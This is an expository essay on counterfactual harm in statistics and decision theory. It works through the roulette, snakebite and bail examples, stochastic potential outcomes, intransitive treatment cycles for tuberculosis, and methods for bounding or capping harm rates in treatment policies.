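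The data can sometimes show that the studies don't match. In the survey, 49% of men took the drug and lived, so if the studies match, at least 49% must live when everyone takes it. The trial's figure is exactly 49%. With one more death among the 1,000 treated men, the calculated survival rate on the drug for men who would decline it would be negative. In a real trial of that size, chance could easily move the rate by two or three points, so even matched studies would often give an impossible answer. A larger shortfall would be evidence of a mismatch, but many mismatches, including the one with sicker men, would produce no contradiction.

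Investigators could avoid the problem by asking patients which treatment they would choose before assigning one at random. Sarvet and Stensrud note that trials rarely record these choices. A trial that recorded them would measure the drug's effect on each group without a survey. Even if its patients were sicker than most, the trial could detect harm to the men who would decline the drug, although the size of the effect might differ in other patients.

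## Chance or hidden differences between people

Using a harm rate means assuming that each person has one definite outcome under each action, even if nobody can find out what it is. This seems reasonable when an inherited allergy determines who dies from a drug, but it is harder to accept when the deaths happen by chance, because it is then unclear whether there is any fact about who would have been better off under a different action.

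### Two guns

In *Russian roulette*, Gelman and Mikhaeil (2024) imagine someone who has to play the game but can choose between two guns. Both hold one bullet, but the first has six chambers and the second has seven. The risk of death is 1/6 with the first and 1/7 with the second, so anyone who wants to live should choose the second, which also stochastically dominates the first.

Now let the six-chamber gun be the default, and suppose that every player has a definite outcome with each gun. If the two outcomes are independent, then

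P(switching kills the player) = 5/6 × 1/7 = 5/42

P(switching saves the player) = 1/6 × 6/7 = 6/42

A harm-averse adviser might subtract 1 for each player the switch kills and add only ½ for each one it saves. The switch then scores ½ × 6/42 − 5/42 = −1/21, so the adviser recommends the gun that is more likely to kill. The same adviser would also reject a gun with ten chambers, because the score for switching to a gun with n chambers is (1 − 11/n)/12, which is positive only when n is above 11.

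Independence is an assumption, and other joint distributions fit the same two death rates. For example, each player might carry a hidden random number between 0 and 1, and the six-chamber gun might kill everyone whose number is below 1/6. If the seven-chamber gun kills everyone whose number is below 1/7, the switch harms nobody. If it instead kills everyone whose number is above 6/7, the switch harms as many people as possible.

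| Per 42 players | Least harm | Independent outcomes | Most harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survive with either gun | 35 | 30 | 29 |
| Saved by the switch | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| Killed by the switch | 0 | 5 | 6 |
| Die with either gun | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| **Score of the switch** | **+1/84** | **−1/21** | **−5/84** |

The harm rate h can be anything from 0 to 1/7, and the score is 1/84 − h/2. The adviser therefore recommends the safer gun only if h is below 1/42, or about 2.4%.

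### Snakebites and lost customers

In another of Gelman and Mikhaeil's cases, people with a snakebite face the same two risks of death, 1/6 under the default and 1/7 under the alternative, but fixed genetic differences decide who dies. Giving harm extra weight makes more sense here because, if the genes that matter under each option are independent, five in every 42 people have genes that would let them survive under the default but not under the alternative.

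Doctors could also use a genetic test to find out which option each snakebite patient would survive, but no test could reveal this for the roulette players. If doctors chose each patient's option based on the results, only the one patient in 42 who dies either way would die.

Gelman and Mikhaeil also describe a business that loses customers according to their Social Security numbers. Suppose it again loses 1/6 of them under one plan and 1/7 under the other. The Social Security numbers determine in advance which customers would leave under each plan, just as genes determine who dies of the snakebite. But a manager presumably cares only about how many customers remain, and so would choose the plan that loses 1/7 of them.

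So a fixed fact about each person does not by itself justify weighting harm more heavily. Suppose someone spins the cylinders of both guns and locks them before the player chooses. Each player now has a definite outcome with each gun, but this gives nobody a reason to pick the six-chamber one.

### Outcomes as probabilities

Gelman and Mikhaeil conclude that people who want to weight harm more heavily than benefit should give each person a probability of survival under each action, instead of assuming that the outcome is fixed. Statisticians call outcomes modeled this way stochastic potential outcomes.

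*A counterexample to the potential outcomes model for causal inference* (Gelman, 2021) describes the exchange with the statistician Andrew Vickers that prompted this idea. Vickers imagines that everyone has to throw two coins and is executed if either lands heads. A treatment that removes one coin lowers the risk of death from 75% to 50%. Vickers sees no sense in sorting people into those who would respond to this treatment and those who wouldn't, just as we don't sort people into six types by the number each would roll on a die. Chemotherapy after cancer surgery seems similar to him because it leaves fewer cancer cells in the body, each of which may or may not mutate and spread.

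Taking away a coin kills no one if the remaining coin would have landed the same way regardless. But if removing one coin changes the throw, so that the other coin's result is independent of what it would have been, then 25% × 50% = 12.5% of people would have survived with two coins but die with one. Vickers's description fits both cases, and it is hard to see what observation could distinguish them.

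If each person has a probability of dying, a treatment can also change everyone's risk by the same amount. This is impossible with fixed outcomes unless the treatment affects nobody, saves everybody or kills everybody, because each person's outcome changes either completely or not at all.

Let p₀ be a person's chance of survival under the default and p₁ the chance under the alternative. Gelman and Mikhaeil's remedy is to apply the unequal weights to the change in this chance:

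score = ½ × max(0, p₁ − p₀) − max(0, p₀ − p₁)

Every roulette player's chance of survival rises from 5/6 to 6/7, so the switch scores ½ × 1/42 = +1/84, and the adviser now recommends the safer gun. In the snakebite case, each person's chance of survival is either 0 or 1 under each option, so the same formula gives −1/21 as before. The remedy therefore gives different results in two cases with identical death rates.

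### How the remedy becomes interventionist

The new formula depends only on the two chances of survival, not on which outcomes go together in the same person. If everyone with the same measured features has the same chances, a trial identifies both. The score is then negative exactly when the average effect is negative, which is also when there is harm under Sarvet and Stensrud's interventionist definition. The factor of ½ doesn't affect the choice.

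The weights still matter when one decision covers people with different chances. Suppose a policy raises survival by 10 percentage points for half the population and lowers it by 6 points for the other half. The average effect is +2 points, but a harm-averse planner who gives gains half the weight of losses scores the policy at (½ × 10 − 6)/2 = −0.5 and rejects it.

It also matters whose probabilities go into the formula. The players all face the same odds because of how the guns work, but patients with the same medical records may have different chances of recovery. A drug that raises recovery from 21% to 49% might raise everyone's chance by 28 points, or it might raise some people's chances by much more and lower other people's. The average score then depends on the joint distribution of people's chances with and without the drug. A trial does not reveal this distribution, just as it does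 not reveal the joint distribution of outcomes.

An investigator can avoid this by using the average chances among similar patients, but that amounts to a favourable assumption, because applying the weights to a group's average chances gives the same score as applying them to fixed outcomes with the smallest harm rate that fits the data. The roulette score of +1/84, for example, matches the one in the least-harm column above.

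### More than one way to score a probability

Koch and colleagues object that a utility for fixed outcomes doesn't determine how to score probabilities. Let y₀ and y₁ be 1 for survival and 0 for death. The adviser's original score for the switch is +½ if it saves the player, −1 if it kills the player and 0 otherwise. A formula that gives exactly these values is

½ × (1 − y₀) × y₁ − y₀ × (1 − y₁)

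But if we put the survival chances of 5/6 and 6/7 into this formula, we get

½ × 1/6 × 6/7 − 5/6 × 1/7 = −1/21

The adviser is back to recommending the six-chamber gun. Infinitely many formulas agree on fixed outcomes and disagree about the probabilities in between. A doctor who had written down the values as a table, with one number for each action and response type, would have to choose a formula before using the remedy at all. Koch and colleagues call these formulas extended counterfactual utilities. (They present the remedy itself as a flat score of ½ whenever the chance of survival rises, instead of 1/84, but the recommendation is the same.)

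They point out that this second formula is equivalent to assuming that the two outcomes are independent, so it unsurprisingly reproduces the original result. Someone who prefers the first formula can argue that a rise in a person's chance of survival should never count as harm. This is a good reason, but it is also the central idea of the interventionist view, so anyone who accepts it has already given up counting the 5/42 as harm.

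Koch and colleagues also prove that, for a choice between two actions, the unequal weights are unnecessary under mild conditions. The conditions are that average outcomes lie within fixed limits, that improving an action's average outcome never weakens the case for choosing it, and that for any given average under the default, the decision-maker is indifferent at no more than one average under the alternative. We can then give each action a score that depends only on its own average outcome, and choosing the higher score always leads to the same decision as using the unequal weights.

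With Gelman and Mikhaeil's formula, these scores are just the two survival chances. With the second formula, the adviser switches only if

p₁ > 2p₀/(1 + p₀)

For the six-chamber gun, the right side is 10/11, so the alternative must have a risk of death below 1/11. This rule gives the same limit of 11 chambers as before, but without comparing two outcomes for the same player. It expresses the asymmetry as a higher standard for leaving the default.

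Gelman may not consider this much of a loss. In a short response to Koch and colleagues, he writes that he doesn't see the appeal of utilities based on counterfactuals and that the idea of regret in decision theory has never made sense to him.

### The same numbers in a bail hearing

Koch and colleagues also argue that the original verdict is not always absurd. They imagine a judge who can release an arrestee or impose cash bail, which may lead to detention before trial. Police would rearrest 1/6 of arrestees after release and 1/7 under bail. If the two outcomes are independent, bail prevents a rearrest for 6/42 of arrestees, or 14%, and causes one for 5/42, or 12%. A judge who counts harm from state coercion twice as much as successful prevention would release everyone, for the same reason that the adviser picked the six-chamber gun, but here the choice seems reasonable.

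The example shows that one formula can be sensible in a courtroom and absurd in roulette, but it is weaker evidence that the judge needs a counterfactual utility. Bail is a burden even for people who would behave the same way without it. A judge who values each avoided rearrest at 1 and subtracts a fixed amount for the burden of bail would also release everyone, if that amount exceeds 6/7 − 5/6 = 1/42. Koch and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary utility gives this result when the amount subtracted is large enough.

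The two judges would act differently if we learned that bail never causes a rearrest and both rearrest rates stayed the same. The judge who counts harms double would start to impose bail, because the score would rise to +1/84, while the judge with a fixed cost above 1/42 would still release people. Some judges might well count harms double, but the decision to release in the original example doesn't show that they do.

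Independence is also a more doubtful assumption here than for the guns. An arrestee whom police would rearrest after release is probably more likely than average to be rearrested under bail too, which would put the harm rate below 5/42.

### Dawid's objection

Dawid and Senn think that treating potential outcomes as real attributes of a patient makes sense only on a "fully Laplacean view of the universe", in which its present state and the laws of physics determine everything that follows. Even then, they find it hard to see how a patient could already have a definite response to a treatment that an outside agent may or may not give, or how that response could allow for conditions that arise only later. Even if the universe is deterministic, we lack the information to predict it, so doctors have to work with probabilities, and Dawid and Senn see no point in imagining what we could do if we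 knew more.

Their last point is persuasive for a doctor choosing a treatment today, but it would be a poor rule for research, because imagining an undiscovered difference between patients often leads investigators to look for one.

Koch and colleagues reply that their results don't require determinism, only a probability distribution over the potential outcomes. They note that Gelman and Mikhaeil accept that fixed and stochastic outcomes can imply the same distribution for a population. This answers the objection that the mathematics depends on a deterministic universe, but it doesn't explain what a probability such as 5/42 refers to if no player has a definite outcome with the gun they didn't use.

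### Counterfactuals without determinism

Judea Pearl's standard account turns any model with chances into a deterministic one by adding unobserved variables that represent how each individual would respond. In *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered*, Beckers (2025) agrees with Dawid that these variables need not correspond to anything real, even if the world is fundamentally deterministic.

In a simplified version of the argument, the most basic description of a system has three possible states, 1, 2 and 3, and each produces a different outcome. A scientist records only whether the state is 1. When it isn't, either of two outcomes could occur, so the scientist's model involves chance. Removing the chance would require another variable that settles the outcome. Beckers requires that the values of real variables can occur in any combination, so the new variable would have to be able to take different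 values while the state is 1. But that would split state 1 into several distinct states, which contradicts the assumption that it is basic.

Beckers therefore gives counterfactuals a meaning in models that keep the chances. The model must include only real variables and every cause of the outcome. The actual outcome then becomes certain, while the chances under the other action stay the same. If a player dies with the seven-chamber gun, the probability that they would have survived with the other gun is still 5/6. Multiplying this by the 1/7 chance of dying gives a harm rate of 5/42.

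This amounts to treating the two potential outcomes as independent once all the causes are fixed. Beckers finds the same assumption in earlier work by several authors, including Dawid, and calls it an artefact of the notation, meant to keep outcomes that never happened from affecting anything else. The 5/42 is then an average of probabilities rather than a count of particular players who would have lived.

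Independence holds only after we take account of every cause, and in medicine this condition makes a large difference. In the trial where 49% recovered with treatment and 21% without it, assuming independence gives a harm rate of 10.7% if patients don't differ in any relevant way. Suppose instead that the genetic marker from the earlier example is the only relevant difference. The treatment harms no carriers, but 42% of non-carriers recover without it and 72% fail to recover with it, so their harm rate is 0.42 × 0.72, or about 30%. Non-carriers are half the population, so the overall harm rate is about 15%.

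An investigator who doesn't know all the causes therefore can't calculate the harm rate this way. Beckers accepts that this limits the account's practical use. It works best for systems that people have built, such as computer programs (including AI systems) and manufacturing processes.

The account also does not solve the roulette problem. On this account, harm has a definite probability of 5/42. An adviser who gives that harm double weight still gets −1/21 and still recommends the more dangerous gun. Dawid's doubts about whether counterfactuals mean anything are therefore separate from the question of how much weight they deserve.

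### What evidence could show

The clearest evidence of hidden differences is a trait that predicts who responds. Vickers gives the coin example but also describes cases in which patients really do divide into types. An antimicrobial drug works only if the microbe is sensitive to it, and some cancer drugs work only if the tumour makes a particular protein. Before there was a test for the protein, responses to such a drug could have looked like chance. Failing to find a predictive trait is much weaker evidence against hidden differences, since investigators may not have tested the right one.

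Repeating a treatment can also help distinguish chance from hidden differences. Gelman and Mikhaeil consider applying a choice repeatedly to one person, which is easiest to picture with a mild electric shock in place of the bullet. If chance decides the outcome, a player can expect seven shocks in 42 rounds with the six-chamber gun and six with the seven-chamber gun, and after enough rounds every player does better with seven chambers. If hidden differences decide it, some players would get a shock from the seven-chamber gun every time and never from the six-chamber gun.

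Doctors can do something similar for a recurring condition. Suppose a drug relieves 60% of migraine attacks, and each patient takes it for two attacks. If fixed differences between patients fully determine who gets relief, 60% of patients get relief both times. If every patient has the same 60% chance each time, 36% do. A result of 48% would suggest that patients differ and that chance, or something about the individual attack, also affects whether the drug works.

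To find out whether the drug's effect varies between patients, investigators also need repeated observations without it. Dawid and Senn describe a similar trial, a double cross-over in which volunteers took each of two formulations of a drug twice. The researchers checked whether the difference between the formulations varied from person to person and found no evidence that it did. The average across the volunteers was a better guide to each person's relative absorption than that person's own measurements.

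Such trials require each person's response to stay stable over time, and Dawid and Senn criticise Mueller and Pearl for assuming this. The effects of the first treatment must also not carry over to the second. Repetition separates differences between people from variation within one person, but it doesn't show whether that variation is due to chance. A patient who gets relief from 60% of attacks may have a 60% chance of relief each time, or some unnoticed feature of each attack may determine the result.

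When the outcome is death, researchers can't repeat the experiment on the same person, and a trial gives the same survival rates whether the drug resembles the guns or the snakebite treatment. Researchers could show that it resembles the snakebite treatment only by finding a trait that predicts the outcome, and no result could rule out that such a trait exists.

In some cases, even a complete search for traits would not distinguish chance from hidden differences between people. A commenter on Gelman's post imagines one world where chance settles everyone's potential outcomes before an experiment, though they stay hidden until it is over, and another where chance settles them afterwards. No experimenter could tell which world they were in, and the commenter doubts that the difference means anything. Gelman replies that the choice still affects how statisticians model treatment effects. If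 they treat outcomes as probabilities, they can start with an effect that is the same for everyone and then look for evidence that it varies.

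## Whether each measure ranks actions consistently

When a doctor has three or more options, comparing them in pairs may not produce a ranking. A ranking has to be transitive, meaning that if B is better than A and C is better than B, then C must be better than A. Sawant and Stensrud show that comparisons of counterfactual harm can break this rule. They recommend comparing average utilities instead, because those comparisons are always transitive.

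### Three options for tuberculosis

Their example concerns patients with latent tuberculosis, an infection that has not become active disease. A doctor can leave these patients untreated or give them antibiotics. Strong antibiotics cause so much nausea that many patients don't finish the course. Weak ones have no side effects but often fail to clear the infection. In either case, the surviving bacteria become drug-resistant. Two imaginary trials produce the following results, with outcomes numbered from worst to best.

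| Outcome | No treatment | Strong antibiotics | Weak antibiotics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Death within a year | 1/6 | 0 | 0 |
| 2. Infection that resists strong antibiotics | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 3. Infection that resists weak antibiotics | 0 | 0 | 5/6 |
| 4. Latent infection | 5/6 | 0 | 0 |
| 5. Cure with side effects | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 6. Cure without side effects | 0 | 0 | 1/6 |

The doctor switches to a new treatment if at least as many patients would be better off as worse off.

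The first trial compares strong antibiotics with no treatment. Half the patients given strong antibiotics recover with side effects. They all benefit, because no untreated patient does as well. The other half get outcome 2. They benefit only if they would otherwise have died, which is true of at most a sixth of all patients. So between 1/2 and 2/3 of patients benefit, and the doctor switches to strong antibiotics.

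The second trial compares weak antibiotics with strong ones. Half the patients would have had outcome 2 with strong antibiotics, and all of them do better with weak ones. The other half would have recovered with side effects, so they benefit only if weak antibiotics cure them without side effects. At most a sixth of all patients benefit in this way. The share of patients who benefit is therefore again between 1/2 and 2/3, and the doctor switches to weak antibiotics.

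With weak antibiotics, five-sixths of patients get outcome 3, which is worse than a latent infection and better only than death. Without treatment, at most a sixth of all patients would die, so at least 5/6 − 1/6 = 2/3 would be better off untreated. By the same rule, the doctor should stop treating people, and the cycle starts again. Someone who paid a small fee for each of these improvements could go on paying forever. Economists call this a money pump, and Gelman and Mikhaeil mention it as an objection to counterfactual utilities.

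Knowing the joint distribution would not remove the cycle. Sawant and Stensrud describe a population in which healthier patients tend to do better under every option, and the cycle there is still as strong as the trial results allow.

| Patients in every six | No treatment | Strong antibiotics | Weak antibiotics | Best to worst for them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Weak, strong, none |
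| 2 | 4 | 5 | 3 | Strong, none, weak |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 3 | None, weak, strong |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | Weak, strong, none |

Four patients in every six gain at each step of the cycle. (Sawant and Stensrud's appendix prints outcome 6 for the third row under weak antibiotics, but only outcome 3 fits the trial results.)

### Dice and majority votes

Sawant and Stensrud adapted the example from non-transitive dice. One such set has three dice with the faces 1, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4; 2, 2, 2, 5, 5, 5; and 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 6. The second die beats the first in 7/12 of rolls, the third beats the second in 7/12, and the first beats the third in 25/36. *Intransitive Dice* (2013) traces the idea to a short 1959 note by Steinhaus and Trybuła, which didn't mention dice.

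Because dice land independently, there is a limit to how probable each win in such a cycle can be. According to *On cyclic and nontransitive probabilities* (2020), the highest probability with which every die can beat the next approaches 3/4 as the number of dice grows. A patient's potential outcomes need not be independent, so cycles of treatments can far exceed this limit. Suppose that each of 100 treatments, compared with the one before it, moves 99 people in every 100 down one place and the remaining person from the bottom to the top. Every switch makes 99% of people worse off, yet the hundredth treatment gives everyone the outcome they started with.

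The doctor's rule amounts to a majority vote in which each patient votes for the treatment that is better for them. *The Probability of Intransitivity in Dice and Close Elections* (2018) studies dice alongside elections, where majority votes can form the same kind of cycle. The six patients above are a standard example, because two of them do best with each option and the three pairs' rankings are rotations of one another. Cui and Han's median rule fails here too, because the median effect of each switch is a gain of one place.

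### Average utility depends on the scale

Under the interventionist definition, a doctor gives each outcome a utility and compares the average utility of each action. Sawant and Stensrud try three utility scales, all of which preserve the order of the outcomes.

| Scores for outcomes 1 to 6 | No treatment | Strong antibiotics | Weak antibiotics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
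| 0, 3, 4, 5, 9, 10 | 4.2 | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| 0, 1, 5, 8, 9, 10 | 6.7 | 5.0 | 5.8 |

The three options tie on the first scale. The other two scales give opposite rankings, mainly because a latent infection is much worse than a cure on one and almost as good on the other. Sawant and Stensrud note that for any ranking of the three options, there is a scale that produces it.

Ranking actions by their average outcome on a fixed scale can't produce a cycle, because each action gets one number and numbers are always in order. The same is true of ranking by the median, conditional value at risk (CVaR) or the survival rate. This consistency is easy to achieve and is no evidence that the ranking is good.

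It also disappears if the scale changes between comparisons. Researchers often reduce a scale like this one to a yes-or-no outcome, and different trials may draw the line in different places:

- The first trial counts survivors. All patients survive with strong antibiotics and 5/6 survive untreated, so strong antibiotics win.
- The second counts patients with outcome 3 or better. That includes everyone on weak antibiotics and half of those on strong ones, so weak antibiotics win.
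- A third counts patients with outcome 4 or better. That includes 5/6 of untreated patients and 1/6 of those on weak antibiotics, so no treatment wins.

A doctor who follows these trials ends up in the same cycle, using only averages. To avoid the cycle, the doctor has to use one scale for every comparison. Sawant and Stensrud leave the choice of scale to the literature on measuring utilities.

### One default for every comparison

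A doctor can similarly make counterfactual harm consistent by keeping the default fixed. In the cycle, the default changed from no treatment to strong antibiotics to weak ones. If the default is always no treatment, the harm rate is zero for no treatment, between 1/3 and 1/2 for strong antibiotics, and between 2/3 and 5/6 for weak ones. The ranges don't overlap, so strong antibiotics harm fewer people than weak ones under any joint distribution, and there is no cycle.

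But the ranking then depends on the default. For the six patients above, the share who benefit minus the share who are worse off is as follows.

| Default | No treatment | Strong antibiotics | Weak antibiotics | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0 | +1/3 | −1/3 | Strong |
| Strong antibiotics | −1/3 | 0 | +1/3 | Weak |
| Weak antibiotics | +1/3 | −1/3 | 0 | None |

Each row is a consistent ranking, but a different option comes first in each. This matters in practice because Sawant and Stensrud measure harm against the existing standard of care, which changes when hospitals adopt a new treatment. A hospital that updated its default with each new treatment would still go through the cycle, but more slowly. To avoid this, it would have to keep measuring harm against no treatment long after it had stopped leaving patients untreated.

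### Counting the size of each harm

Sawant and Stensrud acknowledge that their cycle depends on treating small and large effects alike. Strong antibiotics can save a sixth of patients from death, and weak antibiotics can spare a sixth some side effects, but the doctor's rule gives these benefits equal weight. Among the six patients, every switch moves four up by one place and two down by two, so the gains and losses cancel on the simple scale.

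If gains and losses of the same size have equal weight, expected benefit minus expected harm is the difference in average utility, so there can be no cycle. Richens and colleagues' harm-penalised utility gives losses extra weight, but this doesn't bring the cycle back. Suppose a doctor considers moving from A to B and then from B to C. For every patient,

max(0, U_A − U_C) ≤ max(0, U_A − U_B) + max(0, U_B − U_C)

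Moving directly from A to C never harms a patient more than the two separate steps do in total, and the change in average utility is exactly the sum of the changes from the two steps. So if both steps are worthwhile for a given harm aversion λ, the direct move is too, even when the default changes at each step.

Harm-penalised utility may instead favour leaving things as they are. On the simple scale, each switch has an expected benefit of 2/3 and an expected harm of 2/3, so a doctor with any positive λ keeps whichever treatment is already in use. On the second scale, the doctor switches from no treatment to strong antibiotics if λ is below 2.75.

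The tuberculosis example is therefore a problem for rules that count how many people gain and lose. Sawant and Stensrud also consider counting each person harmed w times as heavily as each person who benefits. In these trials, the doctor never leaves the default if w is above 2. But if 99 people in every 100 gained slightly at each step of a cycle, w would have to be above 99 to keep the doctor at the default.

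Beckers and colleagues compare each option with all the alternatives and count only the part of a loss that falls below a default level of utility. If the default is 4, the value of the patients' present condition on the simple scale, the average harm across the six patients is 1/3 for no treatment, 2/3 for weak antibiotics and 5/6 for strong ones. If the default is 6, the value of a full cure, the average harm is 1 for every option. Each option again gets a single number, so there is no cycle, but the ranking depends on the default level.

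### Coherent preferences over potential outcomes

Koch and colleagues defend counterfactual utilities in general, including those that only count people. They start from the theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern, which concerns preferences between probability distributions. According to the theorem, someone maximises the average of some utility exactly when their preferences satisfy four axioms:

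- **Completeness:** they can compare any two distributions.
- **Transitivity:** their preferences contain no cycles.
- **Independence:** if they prefer p to q, they still do when each is mixed in the same proportion with a third distribution.
- **Continuity:** if they prefer p to q and q to r, some mixtures of p and r are better than q and others are worse.

These distributions are usually over realised outcomes, meaning what actually happens to people. Koch and colleagues instead apply the theorem to distributions over combinations of an action and all of a person's potential outcomes. A counterfactual utility assigns each combination a number, so preferences based on its average satisfy all four axioms.

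This removes the cycle because the same option counts as a separate item to rank when its alternative changes. A patient scores 1 if they do better than they would have done under the alternative, and 0 otherwise. Across the six patients, "strong antibiotics when the alternative is no treatment" averages 2/3, while "strong antibiotics when the alternative is weak antibiotics" averages 1/3. The three options and their alternatives make six combinations, three of which tie at 2/3 and three at 1/3. A cycle appears only if we leave out the alternatives and treat the two entries for strong antibiotics as one.

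Koch and colleagues describe two ways to turn these scores into a choice of treatment. One is menu-dependent, meaning that only the options currently on offer matter. Sawant and Stensrud compare the treatments this way, two at a time, which can produce cycles. For rules that treat the two options alike, with neither as a default, Koch and colleagues show that cycles can be ruled out in general only if the utility is an ordinary one plus a term that is the same for both options. Such a rule always makes the same choices as an ordinary utility.

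That result restates earlier work on regret, the disappointment of learning that another choice would have turned out better. *Transitive regret* (Bikhchandani and Segal, 2011) concluded that preferences based on regret must be intransitive unless they reduce to expected utility. Chang and Liu (2024) give counterexamples to one of its propositions, that anyone whose regret-based preferences are transitive and continuous is indifferent between options with the same outcome distribution. *Transitive regret over statistically independent lotteries* (Bikhchandani and Segal, 2014) assumes that people compare each outcome with the whole distribution they gave up. Under that assumption, regret-based preferences can be transitive without reducing to expected utility.

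In a context-dependent reading, the doctor lists every option in advance and uses a utility that depends on a patient's outcomes under all of them. Each option gets one number, so cycles are impossible, but the ranking of two options can depend on a third that the doctor would never prescribe. For example, the doctor could score an option by how many of the other two would have been worse for the patient. If the potential outcomes are independent, as with the dice, the average scores are 1.11 for no treatment, 1 for strong antibiotics and 0.89 for weak ones, so the doctor prefers no treatment to strong antibiotics. If weak antibiotics did not exist, the doctor would prefer strong antibiotics to no treatment, because they give the better outcome with probability 7/12.

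### Does this answer the objection?

Philosophers have long explained away apparent cycles in preferences by describing outcomes more finely. *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* (Filipović 2024) discusses John Broome's example of Maurice, who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, and Rome to mountaineering. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because staying at home would be cowardly when he could go mountaineering. If staying at home counts as a different outcome when it is cowardly, Maurice's preferences are consistent.

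Broome worried that anyone can use this method. Filipović imagines an investor, Herb, who wants only a high return but prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen and Volkswagen to Fiat, because of odd feelings about each pairing. Herb can also claim that "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" differs from "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen". If every such distinction is allowed, transitivity doesn't rule out any preferences.

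A finer description is more convincing when there is an independent reason for it. Beckers and colleagues discuss a cycle described by the philosopher Alastair Norcross. One early death seems worse than five million headaches. Five million headaches seem worse than five million one-in-a-million risks of death, since people accept such a risk when they drive to the pharmacy for headache pills. But exposing five million people to such a risk from poisonous gas seems worse than one death. Beckers and colleagues reply, citing research on how people judge small probabilities, that people treat the familiar risk of driving as almost zero and exaggerate the unfamiliar risk from gas, so they don't see the two risks as the same harm.

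Many people think it matters whether a patient who died would otherwise have lived, which is also an independent reason to consider counterfactual harm. Koch and colleagues' theorem shows that someone who cares about this can have coherent preferences, which answers the charge that counterfactual utilities are irrational in themselves. The theorem is less helpful to a hospital choosing among three treatments. After three switches, each of which benefited most patients, the hospital is back to leaving everyone untreated. The patients have the outcomes they started with, and describing each switch in more detail doesn't make the three together an improvement.

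Filipović would give up the finer descriptions and accept that rationality requires transitivity only in some domains. Rationality seems to require transitivity when a hospital chooses a standard treatment, because the hospital has to settle on one.

### Consistent but incomplete rankings

First-order stochastic dominance is transitive and needs no utility scale. If, at every threshold, action B leaves no more people at or below it than action A does, and action C leaves no more than B, then C leaves no more than A.

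But first-order dominance doesn't rank any pair of the tuberculosis options. One option dominates another only if it has at least as high an average on every scale, and the second and third scales above rank all three pairs in opposite orders. Giving no treatment leads to the most deaths, strong antibiotics leave the most people with outcome 2 or worse, and weak antibiotics leave the most with outcome 3 or worse. Second-order dominance doesn't rank any pair either, at least on the simple scale.

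With fixed groups and a fixed scale, the no-harm constraint for groups likewise never produces a cycle, but it cannot rank two systems when each is better for a different group.

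## What it costs to limit a harm rate that can only be bounded

A doctor who wants to limit counterfactual harm usually knows only a range of possible harm rates. In the trial with survival rates of 49% and 21%, for example, the harm rate could be anything from 0 to 21%. The doctor can narrow this range by measuring more about each patient, or adopt a rule for deciding without knowing the exact rate. A strict rule may withhold the drug from people it would have saved.

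### Narrowing the range with patients' features

Kallus derives the tightest limits that a trial allows when investigators also record patients' features. Let p(x) and q(x) be the survival rates with and without treatment among people with features x. Then

average of max(0, q(x) − p(x)) ≤ P(harm) ≤ average of min(q(x), 1 − p(x))

In the earlier example, a genetic marker raised the lower limit to 7% and left the upper limit at 21%. Other features can bring the upper limit down. Suppose half the patients have a mild form of the disease and half a severe form.

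| | Survive with the drug | Survive without it | Possible harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild disease | 90% | 40% | 0 to 10% |
| Severe disease | 8% | 2% | 0 to 2% |
| Everyone | 49% | 21% | 0 to 6% |

The drug cannot kill many patients in either group, because few mild patients die with it and few severe patients would live without it. A doctor with a harm aversion of λ = 2 should treat a group if its harm rate is below half the average effect, which is 25% for mild disease and 3% for severe disease. Both groups meet this condition even in the worst case, so this doctor can treat everyone without knowing the harm rate.

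In one of Kallus's simulations, the harm rate could be anywhere from 0 to 50% when the features predict nothing, and the range narrows to a single value, 25%, as they become more predictive. Real features are usually less helpful. Kallus calls those in the French trial of job counselling "somewhat uninformative", though they did improve the bounds. He considered moving people from standard benefits to either private or public counselling, and from private to public counselling. Without features, the lower limit on the harm rate was zero for all three changes. With them, it was above zero even after allowing for sampling error, so each change must leave someone worse off.

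This way of finding harm doesn't require accurate predictions of survival or employment. The lower bound adds up the average losses of the groups that do worse under the change. If a model picks out the wrong groups, the total is smaller, so in a large trial the estimate tends to understate harm.

### Choosing by the largest possible regret

In *Policy Learning with Asymmetric Counterfactual Utilities*, Ben-Michael, Imai and Jiang (2024) weight causing a death more heavily than failing to prevent one. The data then determine only a range for each policy's expected utility, so they choose the policy with the smallest maximum possible loss relative to an alternative policy.

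In the trial with survival rates of 49% and 21%, the gain from treating everyone is 0.28 − λh, where h is the harm rate. With λ = 2, this lies between −0.14 and 0.28. Compared with the alternative, a doctor could lose up to 0.14 by treating and up to 0.28 by withholding the drug, so a doctor who minimizes the largest regret treats. If the doctor instead measures losses only against never treating, withholding the drug cannot lose anything, so the doctor withholds it.

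When a doctor chooses between treating and not treating a group, minimising the largest regret means acting as if the harm rate were at the middle of its range. Here that is 10.5%, and the doctor treats if λ is below about 2.7. The rule does not limit the harm rate, which could still be 21%.

### A cap on the harm rate

Jin and Egami (2026), in *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, set a cap on the share of people who receive a treatment and do worse than they would have done without it. Among policies that respect the cap whatever the joint distribution, the one with the best average outcome ranks people by

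priority = average effect ÷ highest possible harm rate

and treats them in that order until the possible harm reaches the cap. It never treats people whose average effect is negative.

A hospital has to estimate these priorities, and the estimates may be wrong. Jin and Egami therefore use one part of the trial data to estimate them and another part to decide where to stop. In the second part, they look for people who might be examples of harm: treated people who did badly, and untreated people who did well. For each kind of person, they use only the arm of the trial that they expect to give the tighter limit. They then calculate

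(1 + possible cases of harm with at least the new patient's priority) ÷ (1 + people in the sample)

and treat the new patient if the result is no higher than the cap. With 999 people in the sample and a cap of 5%, the patient gets the treatment if no more than 49 possible cases rank as high.

The harm rate, averaged over repeated trials and new patients, then stays within the cap for any size of trial. Poor estimates of priority can make the policy less useful, but they don't affect this guarantee. The guarantee requires binary outcomes, known treatment probabilities, and new patients from the same population as the trial. With records of ordinary care, it holds only in large samples and needs a good model of either the outcomes or how people came to be treated. In simulations where both models were wrong, the harm rate sometimes moderately exceeded the cap.

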